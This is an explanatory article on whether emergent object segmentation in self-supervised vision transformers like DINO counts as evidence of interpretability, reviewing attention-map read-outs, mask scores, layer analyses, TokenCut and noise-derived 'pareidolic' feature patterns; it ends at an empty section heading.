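# Does Emergent Segmentation in Vision Transformers Count as Evidence of Interpretability?

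## What is emergent segmentation, and what would make a vision model interpretable?

Image segmentation is the task of dividing an image's pixels into groups, usually one per object or kind of object. Engineers normally build segmentation models by supervision, training them to reproduce outlines that people have drawn on many images. Segmentation is called emergent when a researcher can recover the outlines of objects, or of their parts, from the internal state of a model that was never trained on outlines. The best-known example comes from DINO, a method for training image models without labels, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021).

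Many researchers have taken such outlines as a sign that a model is interpretable, meaning roughly that people can understand how it works. Whether the outlines support that conclusion depends on what the pictures plot and which of several meanings of "interpretable" the researchers intend.

### From an image to an attention map

Most work on emergent segmentation concerns vision transformers. The transformer was first designed to translate text, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The resulting vision transformer (ViT) first cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224 photograph becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels, three colours), which a learned linear map turns into a vector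 called the patch's token. The model adds a learned position vector to each token, because the tokens would otherwise contain no information about where their patches were in the image. It also places an extra token, called [CLS] for "class", at the front of the sequence, which brings the total to 197. The [CLS] token belongs to no patch, and its final vector serves as the summary of the whole image.

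These vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base-size model. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. Both steps use a residual connection, which adds their result to the token instead of replacing it, so a token that leaves layer 5 is the token that entered plus two updates.

The attention step itself comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. The model multiplies each token by three learned matrices and obtains three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how well the two match. The model divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, d_k, which keeps them from growing too large when the vectors are long. A function called softmax then turns each token's scores into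 positive weights that add up to one. The result for that token is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A layer runs several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The base-size ViT has twelve heads per layer, each working with vectors of length 64. The layer joins the heads' outputs, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the tokens.

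An attention map is a single row of the softmax weights, drawn as a heat map. Researchers usually take the row for [CLS], drop the entry for [CLS] itself and lay out the remaining weights on the patch grid. In an example from *DINO-MX* (2025), a software framework for self-supervised training, a 512 × 512 pixel image has 1,024 patches, so each head yields a 32 × 32 map. For the smaller photograph above, the base-size model produces 144 [CLS] maps (twelve layers of twelve heads), each 14 × 14. Most published maps come from the last layer.

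The map shows only part of the formula, because it plots the weights and omits V. Suppose [CLS] draws on three patches, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), the weighted sum is about (0.67, 0.98). The first patch is by far the brightest on the map, but the second contributed more to the result because its value vector is longer. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) reports a similar objection from earlier work, that the maps rest on the products of queries and keys and discard the model's other components.

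By the time the last layer runs, eleven rounds of attention have already mixed information across the tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads even in the lowest layers attended to most of the image. A bright cell in the last layer therefore marks a token that began as that patch but now also contains information from elsewhere.

### Training, masks and scores

Training determines the values in all of these matrices. In supervised training of a classifier, every image comes with a label such as "mud turtle", and an algorithm adjusts the matrices until the final [CLS] vector yields the right label. Self-supervised training derives its targets from the images themselves instead of from human labels. One version hides some patches and trains the model to predict them. DINO's version feeds different crops of the same photograph through two copies of a network and trains one copy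 to match the other's output. The token is still called [CLS] in such models, although no class label is attached to it. Neither kind of training, as described here, includes information about where an object ends.

Turning a map into an outline takes a further procedure, the read-out. Someone has to choose a layer, choose one head or average over several, and set a threshold above which a patch counts as object. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) uses a common read-out that averages the [CLS] maps of all heads in the last layer and counts every patch above the averaged map's mean as foreground. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes several read-outs that don't use [CLS] and instead compare the patches' key vectors and group the patches that are most alike.

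The standard score for the resulting mask is intersection over union (IoU), also known as Jaccard similarity. It is the area shared by the predicted mask and a human-drawn mask, divided by the area that either covers. If an object occupies 6 patches, the predicted mask has 8, and the two overlap on 4, then together they cover 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 patches, and the IoU is 4/10, or 0.4. Measured by the share of correct patches, the same mask looks much better. It is 97% accurate because it is wrong on only 6 of 196 patches (two missed, four wrongly included), and nearly all of the image is background that both masks leave out. Most papers report the mean IoU (mIoU), averaged over images or classes depending on the benchmark.

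### Presence, use and mechanism

Calling a model interpretable because of such maps can mean at least three things. For example, a map might outline a dog in a photograph that the model classifies as "dog".

The claim of presence is that information about the object can be recovered from the model's internal state. A good IoU supports this claim directly. Taken loosely, though, the claim is easy to satisfy. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what different fields mean by "representation", points out that on the most permissive view, any internal state that varies with the input represents it. Even the raw pixels contain the dog's outline, since a good enough segmentation program can extract it. The DINO result is remarkable because the information is in a format that a plain threshold on a map can extract. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for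 biological vision, where signals leaving the retina already carry information about which object is in view, but only later processing puts it in a form that a simple decoder can read.

The claim of use is that the model's output depends on what the map highlights. If it is true, altering the information about which patches belong to the dog should change the classification in a predictable way. The presence of that information in the map does not show that the model uses it. The researcher, not the model, applies the threshold that produces the mask, so the model never computes the mask itself. A head might outline the dog perfectly and write its result into a direction of the [CLS] vector that has no effect on the classifier's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which information is present but not used. In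 human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task did not require, and the accuracy of a probe (a small model trained to recover such a property) does not reliably track how much the property matters to behaviour.

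The claim of mechanism is stronger still, because it requires knowing the steps by which the model forms the object grouping and what the model does with it. Evidence that the model uses the grouping doesn't establish this. If deleting the dog-outlining head makes the model misclassify the photograph, the head might have been copying the dog's features into the summary. But the same failure would occur if the head had supplied the dog's size or position, or a nearly constant vector that later layers had come to rely on, in which case the outline was incidental.

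The effect of deleting a component also depends on how the rest of the network responds. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the song at once, while permanently destroying that region causes only a passing deficit. In transformers, later components partly compensate for a removed attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which operation a component is supposed to perform, then checking whether a disturbance has an effect where it should and leaves alone the quantities that should not change. Correctly identifying one head's role would still explain only part of the mechanism, which also includes how the roles of different components depend on one another. For the dog, a full explanation would cover how and in which layers patches of the animal come to have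 similar vectors, and how later steps use the result.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a related distinction for explanations of language models. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. It can have either quality without the other. They worry about a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation.

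They also describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because a sensible-looking explanation signals a correct answer, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached that answer.

Two of their rules apply to attention maps. The first is that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-supplied answers, because both measure agreement with what people think the model *ought* to rely on. IoU against hand-drawn masks is such a comparison. It is a sound measure of whether the segmentation is present, but when someone offers the map as an explanation of the model's output, the score measures plausibility. If a classifier recognised dogs by the grass around them, a faithful map would highlight the grass and have a very low IoU.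 The second rule is that "inherent interpretability" is a claim that needs testing like any other, and they include attention among their examples of mechanisms that had been given the label too easily.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than plausibility. Nobody knows the model's true reasons, so researchers rely on proxies, such as erasing the highlighted parts of the input and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with results that can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this and argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

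People can misjudge their own understanding. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, analysed responses from 377 participants about features of six vision transformers. The features were directions in the models' final vectors, extracted with a tool that looks for directions that each represent one concept. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described it in words. They were most confident about DINOv2, the successor to DINO, with an average rating of 3.68 on a five-point scale. Yet DINOv2 came last on the clicking task, scoring 71 against 86 for a supervised model of the same size, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least. The study tested features rather than attention maps, so it doesn't settle anything about the maps, but it suggests that feeling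 you understand a model is weak evidence that you do.

### From outlines to "interpretable"

Researchers have linked attention to interpretability since the transformer was introduced. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of their architecture, and supported this with images of attention weights on sentences. *DINO-MX* now presents interpretability as a settled advantage of vision transformers.

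In *Know Your Attention Maps*, a paper on reading class-specific masks from attention, Hanna and Borth (2025) write that DINO "significantly enhances the interpretability of ViTs". Their reason is that self-supervised ViTs learn class-specific features and produce object segmentations without supervision. This is evidence that the model contains information about objects, but their conclusion seems to claim more. They also call the maps from a later technique "more interpretable" because the technique removes visual artifacts, which concerns how the maps look.

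Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, report emergent segmentation in CRATE, a transformer whose layers they derive from a stated mathematical objective. They see in their results a path to models that are "simultaneously highly performant and mathematically fully interpretable". Their argument also rests on the derivation, which needs separate examination, but a good part of its persuasiveness comes from the segmentation outlines.

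Recent work still treats better segmentation as evidence of interpretability. Nozawa and colleagues add two terms to DINOv2's training objective that tie attention heads to regions of the image, and they state that this substantially improves the model's interpretability. Their evidence is that the maps look clearer and more varied, and that segmentation and object-discovery scores rise. mIoU increases from 63.67% to 67.29% on one benchmark and from 58.10% to 60.68% on another, while accuracy at classifying images by their nearest neighbours in the model's feature space falls slightly, from 81.7% to 80.3%. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that specialised heads could help people analyse the model's behaviour and failures, but say they did not evaluate such applications. Their experiments show better masks, but they did not test whether anyone can predict or explain the model's output better.

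Other papers make the narrower claim that information about objects or segmentation is present in the model. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the attention maps of the DINO family as containing information about foreground objects and their parts. Caron and colleagues themselves wrote in 2021 that the features of self-supervised ViTs "contain explicit information about the semantic segmentation of an image".

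## What did the DINO experiments measure?

To test for object outlines, Caron and colleagues compared masks made from [CLS] attention maps with hand-drawn masks, and used patch features to follow objects through video clips. A small ViT with 8-pixel patches scores almost twice as high on the first test when trained with DINO as when trained with supervision, but only about four points higher on the second. Much of that contrast arises because the first test uses attention maps and the second uses patch features.

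### How DINO trains a model without labels

DINO trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. Both have the same architecture, a ViT followed by a small network called the projection head, which turns the final [CLS] vector into 65,536 numbers. A softmax converts these into probabilities, as if the network were sorting the image into 65,536 categories, though nobody defines the categories in advance. After training, researchers discard the projection head and keep the ViT.

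Each training step cuts random crops from a photograph. Two global crops each show more than half of it, at 224 × 224 pixels, and several local crops each show less than half, at 96 × 96. The algorithm also changes the colours and blurs some of the crops. The teacher processes only the global crops, while the student processes all of them. If a local crop shows little more than a dog's ear, the student still has to produce the output that the teacher gives for a crop showing most of the dog.

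The loss measures the mismatch as a cross-entropy. Write P_t(x) for the teacher's output on crop x, P_s(x′) for the student's output on crop x′, and V for the set of all crops, of which x₁ and x₂ are the global ones. Training minimises

$$\sum_{x\in\{x_1,x_2\}}\;\sum_{\substack{x'\in V\\ x'\neq x}} -P_t(x)\cdot\log P_s(x')$$

Each term is small when the student gives high probability to the same categories as the teacher. With six local crops, the sum has 14 terms, because the algorithm compares each of the teacher's two outputs with the student's outputs for the other seven crops.

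Only the student learns from this loss. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's. After each step, they move a fraction 1 − λ of the way towards the student's current values, and λ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training, so the fraction starts at 0.4% and falls to zero. Caron and colleagues found that the teacher outperformed the student throughout training, and so gave it better targets. When they used a copy of the student as the teacher instead, training failed, and the resulting features classified ImageNet photographs with 0.1% accuracy, which is chance for a thousand classes, compared with 72.8% for the moving average.

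The two networks can also match outputs in a useless way, called collapse, by giving the same output for every image. That output can put all its weight on one category or spread it evenly over all of them. DINO prevents the first form by centring, which subtracts a running average of the teacher's recent outputs so that no category dominates. Centring alone pushes the outputs towards an even spread, so DINO also sharpens them by dividing the teacher's numbers by a small temperature before the softmax. If the numbers for two categories differ by 0.1, the categories receive 73% and 27% of the weight at the student's temperature of 0.1, and 92% and 8% at the teacher's starting temperature of 0.04. Training collapsed when DINO used only one of these operations and worked when it used both.

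The loss also shapes the published attention maps, although no target specified which parts of the image should receive attention. The loss depends only on the [CLS] output, and in the last layer, patch information can reach that output only through the [CLS] token's attention.

### From attention weights to a mask score

The main mask experiment uses ViT-S/16, a small model with 16-pixel patches and twelve layers of six heads. For a given head in the last layer, Caron and colleagues built a mask from the patches with the most [CLS] attention, adding patches until they held at least 60% of the total. Suppose six patches have weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. The first two hold only 55%, so the mask also includes the third. An 80% threshold would add the fourth.

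They compared these masks with the outlines in the validation images of PASCAL VOC12, a standard segmentation benchmark. The table gives the mask scores as percentages, next to each model's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours in feature space (k-NN).

| Training of the ViT-S/16 | Mask IoU | k-NN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 | – |
| Supervised | 27.3 | 79.8 |
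| DINO | 45.9 | 74.5 |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 | 64.4 |
| SwAV | 46.8 | 66.3 |
| BYOL | 47.8 | 66.6 |

An untrained network scores 22.0 because this read-out always produces a large mask. If attention were spread evenly, a mask holding 60% of the weight would cover 60% of the patches. If the object filled a quarter of the image, a random mask of that size would overlap it on 15% of the image, and the two together would cover 70%, giving an IoU of 21%. A mask of the whole image would score slightly higher, at 25%. The supervised model's 27.3 is close to what a mask could score without any information about the object, and DINO's 45.9 is well above it.

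The other three methods also train without labels. MoCo-v2 trains a model to tell a crop of the same image from crops of other images, SwAV to assign crops of the same image to the same cluster, and BYOL to predict the output vector of a slowly updated teacher network. All three score slightly higher than DINO on masks, so the effect doesn't depend on DINO's particular training method. *ViTAMINS Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers with Synthetic Hard Negatives* (Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues, 2026) says that emergent segmentation was "previously considered exclusive" to student-teacher methods like DINO, but the MoCo-v2 score had already contradicted that view in 2021. The paper's own method, which like MoCo-v2 learns by contrasting images, also yields attention maps that follow object outlines, but the paper shows these maps without reporting a mask score.

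Mask scores do not track classification accuracy either. The supervised model classifies best but has the worst masks of the trained models. Among the self-supervised methods, DINO has the highest k-NN accuracy, by about eight points or more, and the lowest mask score, though the four mask scores are too close for their order to mean much. When DINO is trained without local crops, its mask score drops only from 45.9 to 45.1, while k-NN accuracy falls from 72.8% to 67.9% in a matched pair of runs.

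### Choosing the head and the threshold

In the caption to the mask experiment, Caron and colleagues write that the pictures show "the best head for both models" and that the scores come from "these masks". They don't explain how they chose the best head. They may have used the same head for all images in each model, or picked the head that agreed best with the hand-drawn mask for each image. Other researchers wrote a public script for the same kind of score, *evaluate_segmentation.py*, which takes the second approach. It computes the IoU of every head's mask with each labelled object, keeps the highest value, and averages the results.

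Choosing the best head separately for each photograph can raise the score a lot. Suppose one head scores 0.6 on the first photograph and 0.2 on the second, and another head does the reverse. Either head alone averages 0.4, but picking the better head for each photograph gives 0.6. The higher figure measures whether *some* head outlines the object, but picking that head requires a hand-drawn mask of the object. A user with a new photograph and no mask could not reproduce that score.

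The threshold is also reported inconsistently. The main text and the caption give 60% of the attention weight, while the preprint's appendix gives 80% for the same three scores of 22.0, 27.3 and 45.9. Two different thresholds are very unlikely to produce identical scores for three models, so one of the percentages is probably a mistake. The error is more likely to be 80%, because the conference version that Caron and colleagues published in 2021 repeats 60% in both places. The comparison between training methods holds either way, since the appendix lists the scores for MoCo-v2, SwAV and BYOL alongside the same DINO score. But anyone trying to reproduce the absolute numbers has to guess both the threshold and the rule for choosing heads.

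### Following objects through video

The second test uses DAVIS-2017, a benchmark of short videos with hand-drawn outlines. The model receives no further training. The procedure starts from the true mask of the first frame, then gives each patch in a new frame the label of the most similar patches in the previous frame. It compares patches by their final vectors, so it does not use [CLS] attention directly. The score averages region overlap (IoU) and contour accuracy.

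With 8-pixel patches, the supervised ViT-S scores 66.0 and the DINO model scores 69.9. On region overlap alone, the measure closest to the mask score, they score 63.9 and 66.6, so DINO leads by 2.7 points. It led by 21 points on the attention masks, where the same two kinds of model scored 23.7 and 44.7.

The two tests differ in difficulty, so the leads are not comparable point for point. DAVIS supplies the object's outline at the start, so a model need not separate an unfamiliar object from its background unaided. It can do well if patches of the same surface keep similar vectors from frame to frame. Even so, the DAVIS result rules out interpreting the mask scores as evidence that supervised training leaves a ViT with hardly any information about where objects are. The supervised model's patch vectors distinguish objects nearly as well as DINO's, although the last layer's [CLS] attention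 does not show this.

Patch size also affects the tests differently. Shrinking the patches from 16 to 8 pixels raises DINO's DAVIS score from 61.8 to 69.9, as expected from a finer grid, but slightly lowers its attention-mask score, from 45.9 to 44.7.

### Other layers and other training methods

Both original tests used the last layer. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) examined every layer of base-size ViTs trained in six ways. An ordinary classifier and CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, had explicit supervision. DINO and MoCo-v3 learn by comparing crops, and MAE and BEiT by filling in hidden patches. They kept 60% of the [CLS] attention, took the best head in each layer, and compared the masks with outlines from PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with annotated objects and parts.

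In all six models, the mask score reached a plateau around layers 3 to 6. The scores of the supervised ViT classifier and CLIP then dropped sharply near the middle of the network. In earlier layers, they had been much closer to those of the self-supervised models. The supervised ViT's poor result on the original test therefore applies only to its late attention maps.

Walmer and colleagues also report that in the middle and late layers of the classifier and CLIP, attention shifts from object outlines to a few patches at seemingly arbitrary positions. The same patches recur across heads and layers, but their positions change from image to image. The features keep improving for classification in these layers, so the loss of the outline doesn't indicate a worse representation. Walmer and colleagues hypothesize, but don't test, that these layers have finished parsing the scene and are working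 on the final decision.

This repetition probably affects the best-head rule as well. Taking the best head can improve the result when the heads highlight different objects or parts, as DINO's last-layer heads often do, but it changes little when they all highlight the same few patches. Some of the gap between DINO and supervised models may therefore come from this variety among heads, not only from how well a typical head outlines an object.

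Another concern is that photographers tend to centre their subjects. Averaged over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the late-layer attention maps of DINO and MoCo-v3 form a blob in the centre, which Walmer and colleagues attribute to this habit. A fixed central blob would get some IoU on such photographs without any analysis of the image. The only untrained baseline in the original comparison is a random-weight network, which is weaker than a fixed central blob.

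Choosing the best layer for each model also narrows the gap on DAVIS. With 16-pixel patches, the supervised base-size model scores highest at layer 8 (0.59) and DINO at layer 12 (0.60). Both scores come from enlarging each frame and processing it in tiles, which doubles the density of the patch grid in each direction. Without tiling, the supervised model scores 0.34 and DINO 0.32. For these two models, the denser grid raises the score by at least 0.25, while the training method changes it by at most 0.02. DINO has a clearer lead with 8-pixel patches, scoring 0.73 against the supervised model's 0.68.

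The size of this effect makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained a DINO ViT-S/16 for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) without the local crops used in the original training, and measured 39.1 on DAVIS, far below the original 61.8. The original training also ran longer, and details of the evaluation may differ, so no single cause of the drop has been established.

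Another read-out reverses the ranking. Walmer and colleagues averaged the patch features inside hand-drawn object masks and clustered the averages. The classifier and CLIP produced by far the purest clusters, meaning that objects of one kind most often ended up together, with DINO and MoCo-v3 behind them. The masks supply each object's location, so this test measures how well the features distinguish kinds of objects. "Information about objects" covers both location and kind, and a model can capture one better than the other.

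### Object information across heads and layers

Choosing one good head assumes that the information is all in that head. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) use the relationships between patches instead of the [CLS] token. For each head, their method, Object-DINO, measures the similarity between every pair of patches' queries, does the same for keys and for values, and averages the three grids of similarities. It then sorts all the network's heads into five clusters by their averaged grids and selects the cluster with the most last-layer heads.

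Across 4,000 photographs, the selected cluster regularly included heads from layers 8 to 10 as well as the last layer. It mostly left out four of the twelve last-layer heads. In an example image of a man, two of those four miss parts of him and the other two include much of the background.

The selection rule partly determines this result. It labels a cluster "object-centric" because the cluster contains many last-layer heads, based on earlier findings about that layer. Heads in other layers then qualify by resembling typical last-layer heads, which doesn't establish that they pick out objects.

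Better evidence comes from using the selected heads to find objects. Rawlekar and colleagues used them in TokenCut, a method that links similar patches in a graph and cuts the graph into object and background. They measured the share of images in which the resulting box overlapped a true object box with an IoU above 0.5. With features from DINOv3 (a later model in the DINO family), ordinary TokenCut succeeded on 26.0% of the PASCAL VOC 2007 images. Using selected heads from the last layer raised this to 27.5%, and using selected heads from all layers raised it to 30.8%. Two other benchmarks showed the same pattern, with most of the gain coming from the earlier layers each time. The method separates foreground from background but cannot yet distinguish individual objects.

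Object-DINO's maps also differ in kind from attention maps. A ViT computes attention by comparing queries with keys. The researchers instead compared queries with queries and values with values, which the network never does. Their comparisons show that the vectors contain enough information to group the patches, but not that the network groups them.

### Presence, with little evidence of use or mechanism

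Together, the experiments support the claim that information about object outlines is present in ViTs, and in more of them than the original comparison suggested. Supervised ViTs also contain this information, in their patch features and in the attention maps of earlier layers. DINO and its relatives differ from them because thresholding the last layer's [CLS] attention recovers the outlines.

DINO's attention maps give some support to the claim that the model uses the segmentation information, because they plot weights that the model applies when it computes its output. But none of these experiments changed the weights, or the patches they highlight, to see whether the output changed, as a deletion test would. MAE gives a reason for caution, because Walmer and colleagues obtained masks from its [CLS] attention that are comparable with DINO's, although MAE's training sets no target for the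 [CLS] token. A clear outline in the [CLS] map can evidently arise without any training signal on the [CLS] output. Rawlekar and colleagues used their maps as hints for language models that describe images, and the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 26.2% to 18.4%. But a different system used the information there, so the result doesn't show whether DINO's own output depends on it.

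The experiments mainly rule out explanations for how the segmentation emerges. DINO trained without small crops has almost the same mask score, so the segmentation does not depend on matching small crops to large ones, even though the object is often what two crops share. A teacher network is not essential either, because SwAV does not use one. Training is necessary, since random weights score at about chance, but outlines appear by the middle layers under all six methods that Walmer and colleagues compared, including the supervised ones. The well-known contrast between DINO and supervised models may therefore have less to do with how self-supervised models learn to separate objects than with why that separation disappears from the late attention maps of supervised models.

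## Why do stronger models show less emergent segmentation?

DINO's successors, DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025), have better patch features by most measures, but a standard procedure for finding objects from patch features works much worse on them than on DINO. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, traced most of the drop to a pattern in the features that appears even when the input image is pure noise. After they scaled this pattern down, without further training, the procedure found objects in DINOv3's features about as often as in DINO's.

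### How TokenCut finds an object

The procedure is TokenCut, which Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*. It uses the patches' key vectors from the last layer instead of the [CLS] attention map. TokenCut treats the patches as nodes of a graph and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of keys, which depends only on the angle between them. Pairs with a similarity of at least 0.2 get a link of strength 1, and all other pairs get a link of strength 0.00001.

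The algorithm then looks for the split of the patches into two groups, A and B, that minimises

$$S(A,B)\left(\frac{1}{T(A)}+\frac{1}{T(B)}\right)$$

Here S(A, B) is the total strength of the links between the groups, and T(A) and T(B) are the total strengths of the links from each group to the whole graph. Suppose a dog covers 20 patches and grass covers 80, with strong links within each group and almost none between them. Splitting the dog from the grass makes both S(A, B)/T(A) and S(A, B)/T(B) close to 0. Cutting off a single grass patch as group A breaks 79 of its 80 links (counting its link to itself), so S(A, B)/T(A) alone is close to 1.

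With 196 patches there are about 2¹⁹⁵ possible splits, too many to check, so TokenCut solves an easier version of the problem that gives each patch a number instead of a side. The solution is the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue in (D − E)y = λDy, where E is the matrix of links and D is a diagonal matrix of each patch's total link strength. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives every patch the same number, so it can't separate them. TokenCut splits the patches at the average number, takes the side with the most extreme number as the object, keeps one connected region of it and draws a box around that region.

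The usual score is CorLoc ("correct localisation"), the percentage of images whose predicted box overlaps a true one with an IoU above 0.5. With DINO's ViT-S/16, TokenCut scored 68.8 on PASCAL VOC 2007, compared with 45.8 for a box drawn from the [CLS] attention map. The method assumes each image has one prominent object and has trouble with objects that overlap or are partly hidden. In *TokenCut*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe a later version for video that also compares how the patches move.

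### Better features, worse object discovery

The table compares the base-size models on three tests that involve no further training. The keypoint matching results come from *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* by Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026). They took a marked point on an object in one photograph and looked for the point with the most similar features in a photograph of another object of the same kind. The score is the percentage of matches that land close to the correct point. The other two columns come from Lin and colleagues, who used TokenCut to find objects in VOC 2007 photographs and DAVIS-2016 videos.

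| Model | Keypoint matching | Object discovery (CorLoc) | Video segmentation (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-B | 35.5 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| DINOv2-B | 57.3 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| DINOv3-B | 57.9 | 42.5 | 22.9 |

The newer models are far better at matching points and far worse on both TokenCut tests, partly because the tests use different features. The matching scores use the full patch tokens from each model's best layer, while TokenCut uses the last layer's keys. When the matching test also uses keys, still from each model's best layer, DINOv3-B's lead over DINO-B shrinks from 22 points to 4.

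The decline also depends on the read-out. *DINOv3* (2025), the developers' own report on the model, says that the largest DINOv3, with seven billion parameters, scores 66.1 on VOC 2007 with TokenCut, higher than both DINO (61.1) and DINOv2 (55.6). The developers used the final patch features instead of the keys and searched for a suitable similarity threshold. Rawlekar and colleagues measured only 26.0 for DINOv3 on the same benchmark. Lin and colleagues also tried the final features, and their DINOv3-B reached 47.5. Model size and threshold search both differ between these experiments, so it isn't clear which matters more. The results support a drop in the small, base and large models under the usual read-out, but not a general rule that stronger models separate objects less well.

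### What the features contain when the image is noise

The newer models may score low because they have lost information about objects, or because something else in the keys obscures it. To find out which, Lin and colleagues gave each model a 448 × 448 image with independent, random pixel values. Such an image has no objects and no relationship between neighbouring patches, so any smooth pattern across the patch features must come from the model.

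They collected the last-layer keys, subtracted their average and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the keys varied most. Each direction gives one number per patch, which can be drawn as a map on the patch grid. DINOv3-B's leading maps were smooth waves across the whole image. DINOv2-B's mixed gradients with grid-like patterns, and DINO-B's were weak gradients amid noise.

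To measure how smooth a map is, they used Moran's I, a statistic that compares each patch with its neighbours. If c_a is the number for patch a, then

$$I=\frac{N}{W}\,\frac{\sum_{a,b}w_{ab}\,c_a c_b}{\sum_a c_a^2}$$

where N is the number of patches, w_ab is 1 for patches that share an edge and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the w_ab. The value approaches 1 when neighbours have similar numbers, stays near 0 for a random map and is −1 for a chessboard. Lin and colleagues counted a direction as spatially coherent if its value was at least three times 1/√N above the value expected by chance. With 784 patches, this means a Moran's I of about 0.11 or more. The DINOv3-B maps that they show have values between 0.96 and 1.00.

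Lin and colleagues kept the leading directions up to the first one that failed this test. DINOv3-B had 13 out of 768, and DINOv2-B had 62. On natural photographs, these few directions account for 65% of the variance of DINOv3-B's keys and 53% of DINOv2-B's, but DINO's equivalent directions account for little. They call these directions the pareidolic subspace, after pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces and other meaningful patterns in randomness. The comparison is loose because the model's patterns are waves and gradients that don't resemble any object.

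A further measure, the pareidolia index κ, is the share of the response that stays the same from one noise image to the next. Lin and colleagues ran eight noise images through a model, centred each set of keys to get R₁ to R₈, and computed

$$\kappa=\frac{\left\langle \tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}R_i,\ \tfrac14\sum_{i=5}^{8}R_i\right\rangle}{\tfrac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\lVert R_i\rVert^2}$$

The numerator compares the average response to four images with the average response to the other four. Averaging tends to cancel anything specific to one noise image and leave the fixed pattern, which Lin and colleagues call the template. The index is 1 when the keys are identical for every noise image and 0 when nothing recurs. In the last layer, the index averaged 0.22 for DINO, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3.

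When they ran TokenCut on 50 new noise images, DINOv3-B's keys produced the same box every time, covering about half the image. DINOv2-B's keys produced the same box in the top left on 46 of the 50, while DINO-B's boxes were scattered. So a coherent region in a feature map may come from the model rather than the image. On a photograph, such a region could coincide with an object, especially one in a common position.

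Much of the fixed pattern seems to encode position. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a patch's position from its final features. They used 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same in every direction, so the images contained few clues to position. For DINOv2, the probes explained at least 80% of the variation in position. Some features were almost pure ramps, rising steadily across the image whatever it showed. The researchers found similar features in DINOv3 and MAE, but much less positional bias in supervised models such as CLIP. They also found some bias in every DINO model. This is compatible with DINO's low index, because a probe can recover position even from a small part of the variance.

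Earlier in 2026, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues had used a noise image in *INSID3* to find positional directions in DINOv3. They removed these when matching patches between photographs, because patches on the left of one image tended to match patches on the left of another regardless of content. They kept them when grouping patches within a photograph, where they considered spatial structure helpful. *INSID3* and TokenCut group patches differently, which would explain why this seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' results. *INSID3* first divides the image into many small regions, and nearby patches often belong to the same region. TokenCut makes a single cut through the whole image, which a strong left-to-right gradient can easily determine.

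The positional information that a linear model can recover accounts for only part of the effect. Lin and colleagues also tested RASA, which removes the directions that a linear regression uses to predict position. RASA raised DINOv3-B's CorLoc from 42.5 to 56.0, an increase about half as large as the one from scaling down the directions found with noise.

### Recovering the objects

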